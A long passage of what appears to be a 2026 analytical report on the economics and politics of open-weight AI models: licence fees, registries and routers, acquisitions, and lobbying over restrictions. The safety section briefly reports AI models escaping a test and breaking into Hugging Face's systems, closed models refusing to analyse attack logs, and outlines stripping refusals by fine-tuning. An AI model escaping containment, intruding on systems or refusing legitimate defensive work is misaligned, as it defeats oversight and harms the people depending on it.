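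The same formula gives the highest fee a host can pay without losing money compared with the free model.

| How much more K3 sells for | Highest fee |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 43% | 30% |
| 100% | 50% |

At late-2026 prices, a host could pay Moonshot's 30% fee and still keep more revenue from K3.1 Pro than from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A monthly workload of 150 million input and 30 million output tokens costs $600 on K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's own prices, and $317 on V4-Pro at DeepSeek's peak price, which many other hosts also charge. After the fee, the host would keep $420, which is $103 more than it would get from V4-Pro. K3.1 Pro would be more profitable if it cost less than $103 extra to run for that workload. The extra cost could well be significant, since K3.1 Pro needs more memory.

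This room exists because customers think K3.1 Pro is worth nearly twice as much. If DeepSeek released an equally good model under the MIT licence at its current prices, hosts could offer it instead, and Moonshot's fee would have to fall sharply. A host may still accept a lower profit per token on a famous model that brings in new customers. Large cloud firms can also earn money from the storage and other services those customers buy.

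Hosts below the revenue threshold pay no fee, so in principle they could undercut the large ones on K3, but they don't seem to have done this much. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* found that Together AI and Modal sold K3 for about the same as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output, while DigitalOcean and some others were slightly cheaper. The article calls the similar prices unusual because the hosts' costs must differ, but says there is no evidence that Moonshot fixed the price. The fees could be one reason for the similarity. But many hosts of V4-Pro also copy DeepSeek's price, even though they owe DeepSeek nothing, so habit may explain just as much.

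### Why rival models can do the work of a fork

Redis added an open source licence less than fourteen months after it dropped one. The Valkey fork was probably an important reason. It started with the same code and many of the same programmers, customers could switch to it without rewriting much, and three large companies were willing to pay for it.

A fork is much less of a threat to Moonshot. It attached the new terms to K3 from the start, so there is no older, freer version of that model to copy. Anyone can still build on the K2 models, but they would have to pay for a great deal of training to catch up with K3, let alone its successors.

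Moonshot does have to fear DeepSeek, because a customer who is unhappy with Kimi's terms can often switch to another model for less than it costs to move a database. MiniMax's retreat from its ban on commercial use suggests that this pressure works. Developers had complained about M2.7's licence, and free models of similar quality were available. When M3 came out, at least one user thanked MiniMax for listening. Zhipu had also dropped its early restrictions and moved its main models to the MIT licence. It released GLM-5.3-Flash under that licence on the same day that Alibaba tightened Qwen's terms.

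However, this kind of competition is less dependable than a fork. Nobody needed Redis's consent to start Valkey, but hosts can't make DeepSeek publish its next model under the MIT licence. Developers may also copy one another's restrictions. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives prices of $2 for input and $6 for output, which makes the model 20% cheaper than K3.1 Pro for the workload above. But a large cloud firm that switched to it to avoid Moonshot's fee would have to negotiate with Alibaba, which is also seeking a share of revenue from major users, according to Reuters. If DeepSeek and Zhipu adopted similar terms, the best free alternatives would be older models, and the fees could rise.

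### Can anybody own a model's weights?

All these licences assume that the model maker has rights in the weights that it can license. Copyright in source code is well established, but it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights.

American copyright law requires a human author and some creativity, and effort or expense alone isn't enough. A federal appeals court confirmed the need for a human author in 2025, in a case about an AI-generated image. Developers choose a model's design, data and training settings, but they don't choose the trillions of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Compiled programs are also produced by a machine, but they are translations of code that people wrote, while weights don't translate anything the developers wrote. A developer could answer that its many choices about data and training shape the weights enough to count as authorship, and a court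 might agree.

European law also protects databases that took a substantial investment to assemble. But the EU's highest court has held that the investment must go into collecting existing material, not creating new data, so it isn't clear that this protection covers weights either.

Without copyright or a similar right, a licence can still work as a contract, but a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. If one host accepts Moonshot's terms and passes a copy of the model to a second host that has not accepted them, Moonshot might have a claim against the first for breach of contract, but perhaps none against the second. A database company in the same position could sue both for copying its code.

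Large cloud firms are unlikely to rely on this argument just to save a fee, because Moonshot could respond with a long lawsuit and refuse them early access to its next model. The doubt about copyright matters more to smaller hosts in countries where a Chinese company would find it hard to sue, but it also gives the large firms another reason to insist on a lower percentage.

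## Registries, routers and developer tools

A free licence helps only people who can find a model and download it, and most of them do both on Hugging Face, which is a registry, a site that stores files and helps people search for them. GitHub is the main registry for source code, and npm holds packages, ready-made pieces of JavaScript that programmers add to their own programs. Even if every file on a registry is free to copy, the operator has power over users whose programs are set to download files from its address.

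### What an operator can do

In March 2016 the company that ran the npm registry took a package name away from the programmer Azer Koçulu and gave it to the messaging firm Kik. Koçulu removed all his packages in protest. One of them, left-pad, was eleven lines of code that added spaces to the start of text. Thousands of programs depended on it, often without their authors' knowledge, and programmers could no longer build them. npm restored the package about two hours later. The licence let anybody copy left-pad, but that didn't help programs set up to download it from npm.

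An operator can also remove what others publish. In March 2021 GitHub, by then part of Microsoft, took down a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's email server. Criminals were already exploiting the security hole, which GitHub gave as its reason, but some security researchers doubted that it would have done the same for another company's product.

Ranking matters most when a model is new. Research cited by Hugging Face (2026) found that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A model that does not appear on the site's list of popular models in its first week may never attract much interest.

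Defaults can also mislead people. In January 2025, Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, gave people who requested "deepseek-r1" a model with 7 billion weights unless they specified another size. DeepSeek had made this smaller model by further training one of Alibaba's models. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, so some people judged DeepSeek's work by a much weaker model.

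An operator that requires accounts can refuse people. GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 because of American sanctions. An operator can also limit free traffic. In November 2020, Docker Hub, the main registry for the packaged programs that Kubernetes runs, began limiting people without an account to 100 downloads every six hours. The operator also sees what everybody downloads, so it knows which projects are growing before its competitors do.

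### GitHub and npm under Microsoft

Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018. GitHub's new chief executive, Friedman, promised in *Pull request successfully merged. Starting build…* that it would operate independently and support developers' choice of "any language, license, tool, platform, or cloud". The European Commission had approved the purchase without conditions. It reasoned that Microsoft would gain nothing by making GitHub work badly with rival tools, because developers were "willing and able to switch" (reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Mergers*, 2018).

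In 2020 GitHub agreed to buy npm, which then had 1.3 million packages and 75 billion downloads a month. GitHub (2020) promised that the public registry would always be available and free. It still is, and GitHub still hosts public projects for free under any open source licence.

The promise of independence lasted about seven years. In August 2025 GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced he was leaving. Microsoft did not plan to replace him and gave his main responsibilities to its CoreAI group, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025). Developers had stayed in the meantime, and their number grew from 31 million when the sale closed to over 180 million by October 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025).

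Microsoft gained more from GitHub's data than from charging for access. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions* (2026) reports that GitHub trained Copilot, its AI coding assistant, partly on code stored on the site. Other companies could also copy much of that code because it was public, but they can't copy the record of how programmers use Copilot. This record includes what people type, which suggestions they accept or change, and how they move around a project. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on it unless users opt out.

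GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model makers. Business customers are exempt, and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) rules out training on private code in storage, but GitHub can train on snippets that Copilot processes while someone works on private code. Azoulay and colleagues count this kind of user feedback among the scarce assets in AI, and Microsoft gets it because it owns GitHub, where programmers already work.

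GitHub has been less successful at charging for traffic. Its Actions service runs tests whenever somebody changes a program, either on GitHub's machines or on the customer's own. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a charge of $0.002 a minute for private projects that used their own machines. For one machine that is busy all month, this comes to

$0.002 × 60 × 730 = $87.60

on top of what the customer already pays for the machine. GitHub argued that these customers had been using its coordinating software at other customers' expense. It estimated that the price changes would affect only 4% of customers and that 15% of those would pay more, which is 0.6% of the total. Developers protested anyway, and GitHub postponed the charge but kept a price cut of up to 39% for its own machines. The protest worked, although it was against a small charge that GitHub could easily afford to give up.

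### What acquisitions do to contributors

In *Flourish or Perish?*, Chen, Jin and Xue (2022) studied what happens to open source projects when another company buys their sponsor. They combined GitHub's records with two databases of company deals and used difference-in-differences, the method Haese and Peukert later applied to Chromium. They tracked the sponsor's employees separately from outside contributors.

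| Contributors | Work on the bought company's projects | Work on other open source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Rises | Rises |
| The bought company's employees | Falls | Rises |

Chen and colleagues suggest that outsiders take the purchase as a sign that the project is good and expect the buyer's resources to keep it going. The employees now work for a company with other priorities. Both groups moved more of their work to the buyer's projects when the buyer had experience with open source and its own projects resembled those it had bought.

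These results are encouraging for open source in general but less so for people who depend on one project. An outsider who fixes a few bugs does not replace an employee who understood the whole program. The study also does not measure who makes decisions after a purchase.

The buyer's motives also seem to matter. *Collaboration post‐acquisition*, a study of 143 acquisitions and 298 projects, found that contributions from the bought company and its partners tended to rise when the buyer wanted to protect a project that was useful to it, and to fall when the buyer wanted the code or staff for something else. Users have trouble telling these buyers apart because both usually make the same promises on the day of the sale.

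### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Hugging Face makes money from company subscriptions and renting out computing power, and stores most public models for free. In 2025 it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, which all wanted influence over AI, had invested in it, but none of them owned it outright.

Hugging Face, which investors had valued at $4.5 billion in 2023, hired a bank in August 2026 to look for buyers, according to Free Press Journal's *Hugging Face Exploring Potential Sale Deal* (2026). On 3 September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.9 billion (Deutscher, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026). By then, 18 million developers and over 200,000 companies used the site (AlleyWatch, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face in $12.93B Deal*, 2026). Nvidia is paying about $720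 per developer, roughly three times what Microsoft paid per developer for GitHub.

Nvidia has little reason to close the registry or charge for downloads, since every downloaded model may need its chips. It has more reason to favour models and software that run best on those chips. Most models on Hugging Face are already optimized for Nvidia, and Nvidia publishes more there than any other large technology company. In 2025 Hugging Face opened a Kernel Hub, which supplies the fast routines that models need on Nvidia's and AMD's chips. If the Nvidia routines for a new model were ready on the first day and AMD's came a month later, AMD would miss most of the six weeks in which people pay attention to the model, even if nothing were removed from the registry.

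Another company could now exploit AMD's dependence on it, as chip makers feared Meta would do to them before it gave up control of PyTorch. But AMD can publish its routines elsewhere, and obvious favouritism would give model makers a reason to leave.

Before the sale, Hugging Face rarely used its power to remove models. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. Makers can also withdraw their own models. The company Runway deleted its copy of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, which broke programs that downloaded it automatically. Other people soon put copies back on the same site, which the licence allowed.

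### Running models locally

People who run models on their own computers depend less on a registry, because they need it only once per model. Many of them use llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov wrote in March 2023 to run Meta's leaked LLaMA on a MacBook. It reads GGUF, a file format that holds a model's weights and the settings needed to run it. Ollama, which began as an easier way to use llama.cpp, was one of the ten most active open source projects on GitHub in 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025).

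Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face promised that llama.cpp would stay open source and that his team would keep its technical independence. By buying Hugging Face, Nvidia therefore also becomes the employer of the people who maintain the main program for running models without Nvidia chips. Nvidia could reassign them, but the MIT licence would let others continue the program, and GGUF files would work in their version. Ollama would be even easier to replace, since most of what it adds is convenience.

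### Stripe and OpenRouter

A router gives customers one address for many models and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. Stripe, a payments company, agreed on 19 August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, which it says offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers. Neither company disclosed the price, but press reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) range from over $7 billion to over $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier, according to Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026).

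A router's most important power is deciding which host gets a request when the customer hasn't chosen one. OpenRouter has by default favoured cheaper hosts, in proportion to one over the square of the price. Suppose two equally reliable hosts charge $4 and $5. The cheaper one gets

(1/4²) / (1/4² + 1/5²) = 61.0%

of the requests. If the router dropped the squares, the share would fall to 55.6%. The host would lose about 9% of its business through a change that few customers would notice.

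Stripe doesn't make models, so it has less reason than Nvidia to favour particular ones. OpenRouter's founder, Alex Atallah, described the router in the announcement as a "neutral layer", and that may well remain true. But Stripe already processes many AI companies' sales, and with OpenRouter it can also see what they spend on models. Stripe presents this as a way to help customers manage both revenue and spending. Stripe would also learn a lot about which of them are profitable.

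Outsiders rely on OpenRouter's data too. Mozilla used its public rankings to find that most of the busiest models in August had open weights. If Stripe stopped publishing the rankings, outsiders would lose one of the best sources of information about the market, while Stripe would still have it.

Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) calls the router a "strategic control point". Semafor instead thinks that routing could become a cheap, interchangeable service, and that Stripe mainly wants the relationship with customers. How much control Stripe gets depends on how hard it is to leave. If Stripe raised OpenRouter's fee, a customer would recover the cost of moving after

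T = M / (S × Δf) months

where M is the cost of moving, S is monthly spending on models and Δf is the increase in the fee. If moving costs $10,000 and the fee rises by 3 percentage points, a company that spends $100,000 a month recovers its money in a little over three months. One that spends $1,000 a month would need almost 28 years. In practice small customers often have simple programs that they can move in an afternoon, but a small company with a complicated setup would probably just pay.

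*Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, an article from Mozilla's AI company, Mozilla.ai, warns that customers who keep all their routing rules with one vendor face a rushed migration if the vendor changes owners. Mozilla.ai has an interest in this argument because it is building an open source alternative called Otari, but the advice to keep a copy of one's routing rules is still sensible.

### Purchases of open developer tools

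AI companies and chip makers have also bought the companies behind several open tools.

| Buyer and date announced | Project | What it does | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Bun | Runs JavaScript programs | Bun stays open source under the MIT licence |
| Nvidia, December 2025 | Slurm, from SchedMD | Shares out a supercomputer's time among users | Slurm stays open source and works with other makers' hardware |
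| OpenAI, March 2026 | Promptfoo | Tests AI applications for mistakes and security holes | Promptfoo stays open source |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | uv and Ruff, from Astral | Install Python packages and check Python code | OpenAI keeps supporting the open tools |

Anthropic's purchase of Bun looks like the protective kind, because its coding assistant, Claude Code, runs on Bun and problems in Bun would affect it. OpenAI's purchase of Astral is harder to classify. OpenAI wants its coding agent, Codex, to work well with Python tools, but it also assigned Astral's staff to the Codex team, where they could easily end up spending more time on Codex and less on uv.

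Slurm matters most for competition among chip makers because many of the world's largest supercomputers, including some with AMD chips, use it. Its licence, the GPL, doesn't require Nvidia's engineers to support new AMD chips as quickly as new Nvidia ones.

### What it costs to leave

A project's files are the easiest part to move off a registry. Git, the program behind GitHub, gives every developer a full copy of a project's history. In November 2025, the developers of the programming language Zig moved their main code to Codeberg, a site run by a German non-profit, after complaining about the quality of GitHub's Actions service. They left their old bug reports behind and risked losing donations that came through GitHub.

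| Service | What users can take with them | What they leave or have to rebuild | Difficulty of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code and its history | Automated tests, discussions, contributors' accounts | Moderate |
| npm | Packages | The names and address that other programs rely on | High |
| Hugging Face | Weights in standard formats | Discussions, download counts, hosted demonstrations | Moderate |
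| llama.cpp and Ollama | Weights and the program itself | A few settings | Low |
| OpenRouter | Prompts and most code | Routing rules, spending limits, usage records | Low to moderate |
| Bun, uv and Slurm | The whole program | The programmers who maintain it | Low at first, higher as the copy ages |

These ratings are for one user or project. Replacing a whole registry is much harder because everybody else has to move too. AI agents are also making GitHub more expensive to copy. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that the number of changes saved on the site rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month, and that GitHub needed 4 million more processor cores to handle them.

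The main cost of running a mirror for models, which is a second site with the same files, is traffic. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 GB, so storing them at 2 cents per gigabyte per month costs $31 a month. If sending data costs 5 cents per gigabyte, one download costs $78 and 10,000 downloads cost $780,000. A university could keep a copy of every important model, but it couldn't afford to let everyone download them.

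Users can easily switch to a mirror. Programs that use Hugging Face's software usually name only the model, and the software fills in the address, which users can change with one setting. They can verify a copy by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's. Many people in China already download models from mirrors because the government blocks Hugging Face. The largest alternative there, ModelScope, belongs to Alibaba, so a model maker that moved to it to avoid depending on Nvidia would instead depend on a company that sells competing models.

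## Lobbying for and against openness

Governments can change the value of an open release by exempting open models from a rule or by restricting who may use them. Companies lobby for both, and most can cite a public benefit as well as a commercial one.

### Exemptions and burdens

A rule can entrench a firm in two ways. The firm may win an exemption by calling its product open while keeping the control rights, or it may win a restriction that burdens its open competitors more than itself. Fixed costs alone can create this unequal burden. If a law requires $20 million of safety tests for each new model, testing one model costs 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $200 million.

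Nearly every rule helps somebody, so a benefit to a firm doesn't prove capture. The rule must also favour the firm more than its stated public purpose requires, which can be judged by comparing it with the narrowest rule that would serve that purpose equally well. If the purpose is to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, a law against releasing models that can do so may be narrow enough, but a law against releasing any weights would be too broad because it would also remove harmless competitors.

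### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open models have to meet only the requirements on copyright and training data. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and they can't charge for the model, for example by making users buy technical support.

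The exemption ends when a model poses what the law calls systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. With N at 104 billion, as in Kimi K3, a model crosses the line after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Moonshot used for the older K2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would have to read about 62 trillion. The exemption therefore mainly covers smaller models, but a company of any size can claim it for them.

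The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require the licence to let anyone use, change and share the model, as MIT, Apache 2.0 and copyleft licences do. Licences don't qualify if they allow only research, set limits by number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. That excludes Llama, with its limit of 700 million users, and Kimi K3, which large hosts can't sell without Moonshot's consent.

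Several groups lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face and four non-profit organisations asked the EU to protect people who develop models openly or share them on public sites. The French start-up Mistral, which published its first model under the Apache licence that September, wanted the law to regulate applications rather than models. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model makers in place of binding rules. The final law kept binding rules, with some exemptions for open-source models. In February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote, Mistral released its best model without the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

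The exemption that became law mostly passes the test. An open release already makes public some of what the documentation would contain, and the remaining duties concern things that weights don't show. The three governments' proposal would have failed the test because it would also have spared the largest closed developers, even though a limit based on size could have protected European start-ups. The proposal also partly supports Widder, Whittaker and West's argument that companies use talk of openness to win lighter regulation.

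### The American debate of summer 2026

In the United States the argument was about restricting open models, especially Chinese ones. Officials had considered four measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- using supply-chain powers against Chinese open models
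- letting American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- publishing a security warning about Chinese developers

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those colleagues had left by July 2026, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 and the idea of a ban came back. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An anonymous source told Axios that such labs or their allies had brought the administration ideas for a ban every three to five months. Axios did not name the labs.

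On 24 July Nvidia and 24 other signatories published an open letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) remarked that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta's newest Muse Spark was closed at the time. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

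| Company | What it sells | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Opposed restrictions and wanted American firms to be free to use Chinese models |
| Microsoft | Cloud services, including open and closed models | Signed the letter |
| Meta | Advertising and access to models | Signed the letter |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services and mostly closed models | Signed after the first 25 |
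| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Signed after the first 25 |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Did not sign, but opposed a ban and wanted safety tests for open and closed models |

Amazon and the chip maker AMD were not among the first 25 signatories.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position. This predicts Nvidia's position well but OpenAI's poorly, because a ban would remove some of OpenAI's competitors. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) also suggests that OpenAI may have feared a government that decides which models companies can sell, since the company had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Signing a letter also requires very little of a company.

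Spending on lobbying gives a rough idea of each company's resources. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) lists second-quarter spending of $5.99 million for Meta, $3.57 million for Google, $2.69 million for Microsoft and $1.2 million for OpenAI. These four signatories together spent about $13.5 million, compared with nearly $2 million for Anthropic. But the totals include lobbying on other issues, from child safety to copyright, so they don't show how much any company spent on open weights.

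In early August, the White House completed a voluntary plan for reviewing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan would exclude open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

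Practical problems probably mattered as much as lobbying. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* described a ban as nearly impossible to enforce once people can download the weights. American companies also had few alternatives that were as good and as cheap. British and American government testers had just found that Kimi K3 was much worse at cyberattacks than the leading models, which made the danger look less urgent.

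Supporters of restrictions turned to government purchasing. In a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) raised concerns about American companies' reliance on Chinese models. Semafor reported that he wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using them because the weights might contain hidden backdoors that audits would miss. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two later proposals in Congress. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models, and a clause in the Senate's defence bill would extend a Pentagon ban to derivative models. Under that clause, the Pentagon could not use Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi K2.5. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

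### The threat to blacklist Moonshot

The threat to Moonshot arose from the charge that it had copied Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and often legal, but officials said Moonshot had done it covertly and on an industrial scale. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's head disagreed with the White House, which also accused Moonshot of using banned chips. Moonshot and China's Commerce Ministry both rejected the distillation charge. The ministry also argued that Chinese and American companies both distil models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

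Treasury Secretary Bessent's threat covered sanctions as well as the Entity List. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it seemed certain that some Chinese companies would be listed. However, an official told Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, that the discussions about Moonshot were preliminary. In September three US security agencies named Moonshot among six companies engaged in "malicious" distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), but no listing followed. On 25 November the Commerce Department added seven companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List on suspicion of being a route for smuggled chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Moonshot was not one of them, and the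 threat had not been carried out by the start of December.

Diplomacy may explain the delay in listing DeepSeek. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the blacklist, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Amazon and Microsoft, which now share revenue with Moonshot, also have something to lose from a listing.

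Being put on the Entity List would hurt Moonshot more than its users. The list restricts what companies may send to a listed firm, and CTech expects a listing could limit Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services. That would make its next model harder to train. Its existing models would stay in use, because the list does not by itself stop Americans from running weights they can download. Zhipu is on the list, yet Nvidia published its own version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

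### China's position

In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers. They also suit companies short of chips, because much of the computing happens on other people's machines.

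Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end China's open-weight releases, because the state watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely reason to stop them. The government could do so, and Uren reported in July that it was apparently considering export limits on AI technology, including open weights.

In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee describe open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. They compare it to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a model is often cheaper to replace than a telephone network. But if China stopped releasing open models, users would lose access to future versions, and American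 closed labs would be rid of some of their strongest competitors without having to lobby against them.

### The safety case for restriction

A closed model runs on machines that its maker controls, so the maker can look for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its two most advanced models offline, and they stayed offline for 18 days. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model that had already been copied to thousands of computers.

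Safeguards are also easy to remove from downloaded weights. A model refuses to help with an attack because its training made refusal likely. An attacker can train it further on examples in which it complies, and each step adjusts the weights to make refusal less likely. The House committees estimated that doing this to Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

In September an American developer reported that that model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer has an interest in this conclusion, but the US standards agency NIST also called it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The committees cite reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks that autumn used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

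The risk may be worse in biology than in software, where a company can often fix a security hole within days. In a July statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while a defence would take years.

Developers can also release a withheld model later, but they can't take back a released one. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

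p × H > b × t

where p is the chance that waiting reveals a serious danger, H is the harm it would then prevent, b is the monthly benefit of the release and t is the number of months. Even with p at 1%, preventing $100 billion of harm would justify giving up almost $1 billion in benefits.

### Where restriction sends users

Critics reply that H is smaller than it looks because attackers have other sources. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group a rate λ at which it finds an equally useful substitute. The capability that a release adds for a group after t years is

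q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, who have fewer ways to get around a restriction. After one year, release adds 39% of the model's full usefulness for those attackers and 50% for defenders. But it adds nearly 100% for casual attackers with no other source. The rates are assumptions, and in Commey's calculations each of four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, comes out best under some of them.

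In *Model Panic*, the free-market R Street Institute argues that restriction mainly moves users elsewhere. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 one day after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, and customers who had lost access could turn to it. Two security firms also used older open models to get results comparable to Mythos's on the same programs. The firms' results are weaker evidence than they seem, because repeating a discovery is easier than making it.

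Restricting open models at home could also leave defenders dependent on a few companies with closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed models refused, for security reasons, to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines.

These replies are strong against a national ban on business use, which criminals would ignore anyway. They are much weaker against a rule that stops the most dangerous models before release, provided other countries have such a rule too, because a restriction can't push attackers to an equivalent model if none exists anywhere.

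### Judging an interested firm's safety argument

A company's financial interest is a reason to check its argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Readers can apply the capture test to each proposal separately, whoever makes it.

| Proposal | Stated purpose | Who gains commercially | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use of Chinese open models | Prevent cyberattacks and hidden backdoors | American model makers | Security rules for sensitive systems |
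| Ban on government use | Protect government systems | American model makers | Limit it to sensitive systems |
| Chip export controls | Keep hostile states from leading in AI | American model makers | None is obvious |
| Action against distillation | Prevent theft of technology | Closed labs | Penalties for fraud, with ordinary distillation left alone |
| Safety tests for capable models | Find dangers before release | Firms that can easily afford the tests | Exempt weaker models and subsidize tests for small firms |

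A company's arguments against its own interest are also informative. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, even though he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He also wanted mandatory tests for closed models, including Anthropic's. These positions are decent evidence that his safety concern is sincere. His support for action against distillation is weaker evidence, because distillation directly threatens Anthropic's income. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic said in October that its technical defences had cut the reasoning others could extract from its models by 90–99%. Sacks suggested that such defences reduce the need for government action, but Anthropic warned that copying would move to less protected companies unless they adopted similar defences.

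The signatories to Nvidia's letter also admit, against their own interest, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But Nvidia has not applied its argument for openness to CUDA, which helps keep customers on its chips. Its case for open models may still be right, although its conduct adds little support.

The details of a safety test matter more than the sincerity of whoever proposes it. If a model can pass only when nobody can remove its safeguards, open models will nearly always fail, and a rule that looks neutral will effectively ban them. A fairer test would measure what each model can do without safeguards and estimate how likely attackers are to get it in that state, including by stealing a closed model or tricking it into bypassing them. An open model that is weak at biology would pass. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus would fail if anyone could download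 it, and would pass as a closed service only if the protections were good enough.

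## Projects that stayed independent

No company controls Linux, PostgreSQL or LibreOffice, although companies had much the same opportunity to take them over as they had with Chromium and Redis. All three are free to copy, many people depend on them, and paid programmers do most of the work. LibreOffice did, however, go through a bitter split in 2026.

### Linux

Linux is a kernel, the part of an operating system that shares out the processor, memory and devices among programs. It runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. In 2001 Microsoft's Steve Ballmer called it "a cancer", but by 2012 Microsoft was one of its twenty largest contributors, as Birkinbine recounts in *Incorporating the Digital Commons*.

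Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers in Linux 6.19, which took ten weeks. The developers worked for at least 227 employers. Intel made 11.1% of the changes, Google 7.7% and Red Hat 5.8%, while people known to have no employer made 3.9%. In Birkinbine's figures for 2017, Intel made 13.1% and people without an employer 8.2%. Linux has therefore come to rely less on volunteers without becoming more dependent on its largest contributor.

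Influence also comes from approving other people's work. A developer sends a change to the maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel. The maintainer checks it, signs it and passes it on towards Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still makes the releases. Meta wrote only 2.6% of the changes, but maintainers who work for Meta gave 11.8% of the signatures on other people's changes, and no company gave more.

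The copyleft licence also prevents a takeover, since thousands of copyright owners would have to agree to new terms. Torvalds himself owns the trademark.

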